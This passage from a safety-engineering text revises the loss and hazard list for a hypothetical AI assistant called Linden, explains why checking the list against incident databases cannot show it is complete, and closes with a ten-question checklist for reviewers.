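The ropeway case exposed a mistake in the description of use. The team had written that the stakes for trips and outings were lost money or a wasted day, but a wrong timetable can strand people on a mountain after dark. The team corrected the description. H1 had covered only advice about health, money and legal rights, so they widened it to any information that someone's safety depends on.

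The team needed a new hazard for the school shooting. H2 covers users who may harm themselves, and H5 covers help that Linden gives an attacker, but neither covers a provider that has seen signs of an attack and does nothing. The team defined the new hazard as a warning that nobody with authority has assessed, which it could do because its boundary includes the staff who handle safety reports. It rejected "The provider does not report a violent conversation to the police" because many violent conversations come from novelists and angry teenagers, and reporting them all would disclose private facts about people who were no danger to anyone.

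The photograph met the reopening condition in the last row of the exclusions. It also gave the team a state that someone at the provider could prevent, which the team had lacked. The loss is to shared knowledge, since thousands of people could get the same wrong answer during a war.

The revised entries are:

| Entry | Wording | Leads to | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, reworded | Linden gives information that does not fit a person's situation, when health, safety, money or legal rights depend on it | L1, L2, L4, L6 | Linden must give such information only if it fits the situation |
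| H9, new | The provider holds signs of a serious threat to somebody's life, and nobody with authority to act has assessed them | L1 | Someone with that authority must assess such signs in time to protect the person |
| L8, new | People lose a reliable way to tell whether evidence of a public event is genuine | | |
| H10, new | Linden declares evidence of a public event genuine or fake without good grounds | L8 | Linden must make such a judgement only on grounds that a user can check |

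The list now has eight losses and ten hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend about ten hazards at most, so adding another will probably require merging some.

### Why passing the check does not show completeness

After the revision, all six incidents have a loss and a hazard, which is expected because the team changed the list to fit them. A fairer test uses an incident that played no part in the revision, and the team found another gap with the first one it tried. Atherton writes about a ChatGPT user who had customised the system as an "AI boyfriend" and reportedly spent more than 20 hours a week with it. The user described intense grief when the chatbot's context window, the stretch of conversation it can take into account, was reset. H3 covers any withdrawal from other people, but no hazard covers a provider suddenly erasing what a user has come to depend on. Linden's memory makes this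 more likely, so the team recorded the gap as open and gave the psychologist a month to propose a wording.

Passing a few fresh incidents would not prove much either. Suppose the list fails to cover one incident in five, and somebody picks six at random. The chance that all six pass is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

A list with a serious gap would therefore pass about a quarter of the time. If we checked sixty incidents, such a list would rarely pass, but we would still be testing it only against the kinds of harm that people report.

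Reported incidents are not a random sample of harms. Atherton describes the database's public record as a fraction of what goes unreported, and warns that its clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, one deliberate search of local news produced a large group of entries from Kosovo. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor with about 17,600 incidents and hazards. Its count comes from news articles, so it also depends on what journalists consider newsworthy.

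Needless refusals, for example, seldom make the news. Atherton's roundup for February to April groups nine entries under chatbots and AI companions, and none concerns an assistant refusing someone who needed an answer. If Linden's team had left out L7 and H8, it could not have found the omission from its six incidents.

Vague hazards also pass the check more easily. A list with the single entry "Linden behaves badly" would cover every reported incident. Even with specific wording, deciding whether an incident fits takes judgement. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers to find out whether models could classify incidents as consistently as people do. Linden's team could have two people match incidents to hazards separately and then discuss any disagreements. If they often disagree about the same hazard,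 its wording is probably too loose.

Finally, incident databases only cover products that already exist. Few of those products have combined long-term memory, a saved payment card and teenage users, so the worst thing that could happen with Linden may not have happened to anyone yet.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who did not take part in the analysis can go through these questions in an hour or two. The signs of failure are useful because the reviewer can see them in the record without needing the team to explain it.

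| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Can someone inside the boundary act on every hazard, and will that person receive the analysis? | A constraint begins "Users must" or "Parents must" |
| 2. Could each assumption prove false, and would a named person notice? | "Users will behave responsibly", with nobody's name beside it |
| 3. Does the description of use include things that people will do against the rules? | Every use in it could appear in an advertisement |
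| 4. Does the list cover people who never open the product? | Every loss belongs to a user or to the company |
| 5. Does each loss state who loses what? | Words such as "harm", "trust" or "inappropriate" stand where a person's loss should be |
| 6. Would needless refusals count against the product? | An assistant that refused every request would satisfy every constraint |
| 7. Is each hazard a state that the provider wants to prevent every time? | The product has to be in that state to do its job, or the entry names a filter or another cause |
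| 8. Does any hazard take more than one conversation to develop? | A tester could check the whole list with single prompts |
| 9. Do the constraints leave the design open? | One of them requires a pop-up, an age check or a particular filter |
| 10. Has anyone tested the list against incidents that its authors did not choose? | The check changed nothing, or one broad hazard covered every incident |
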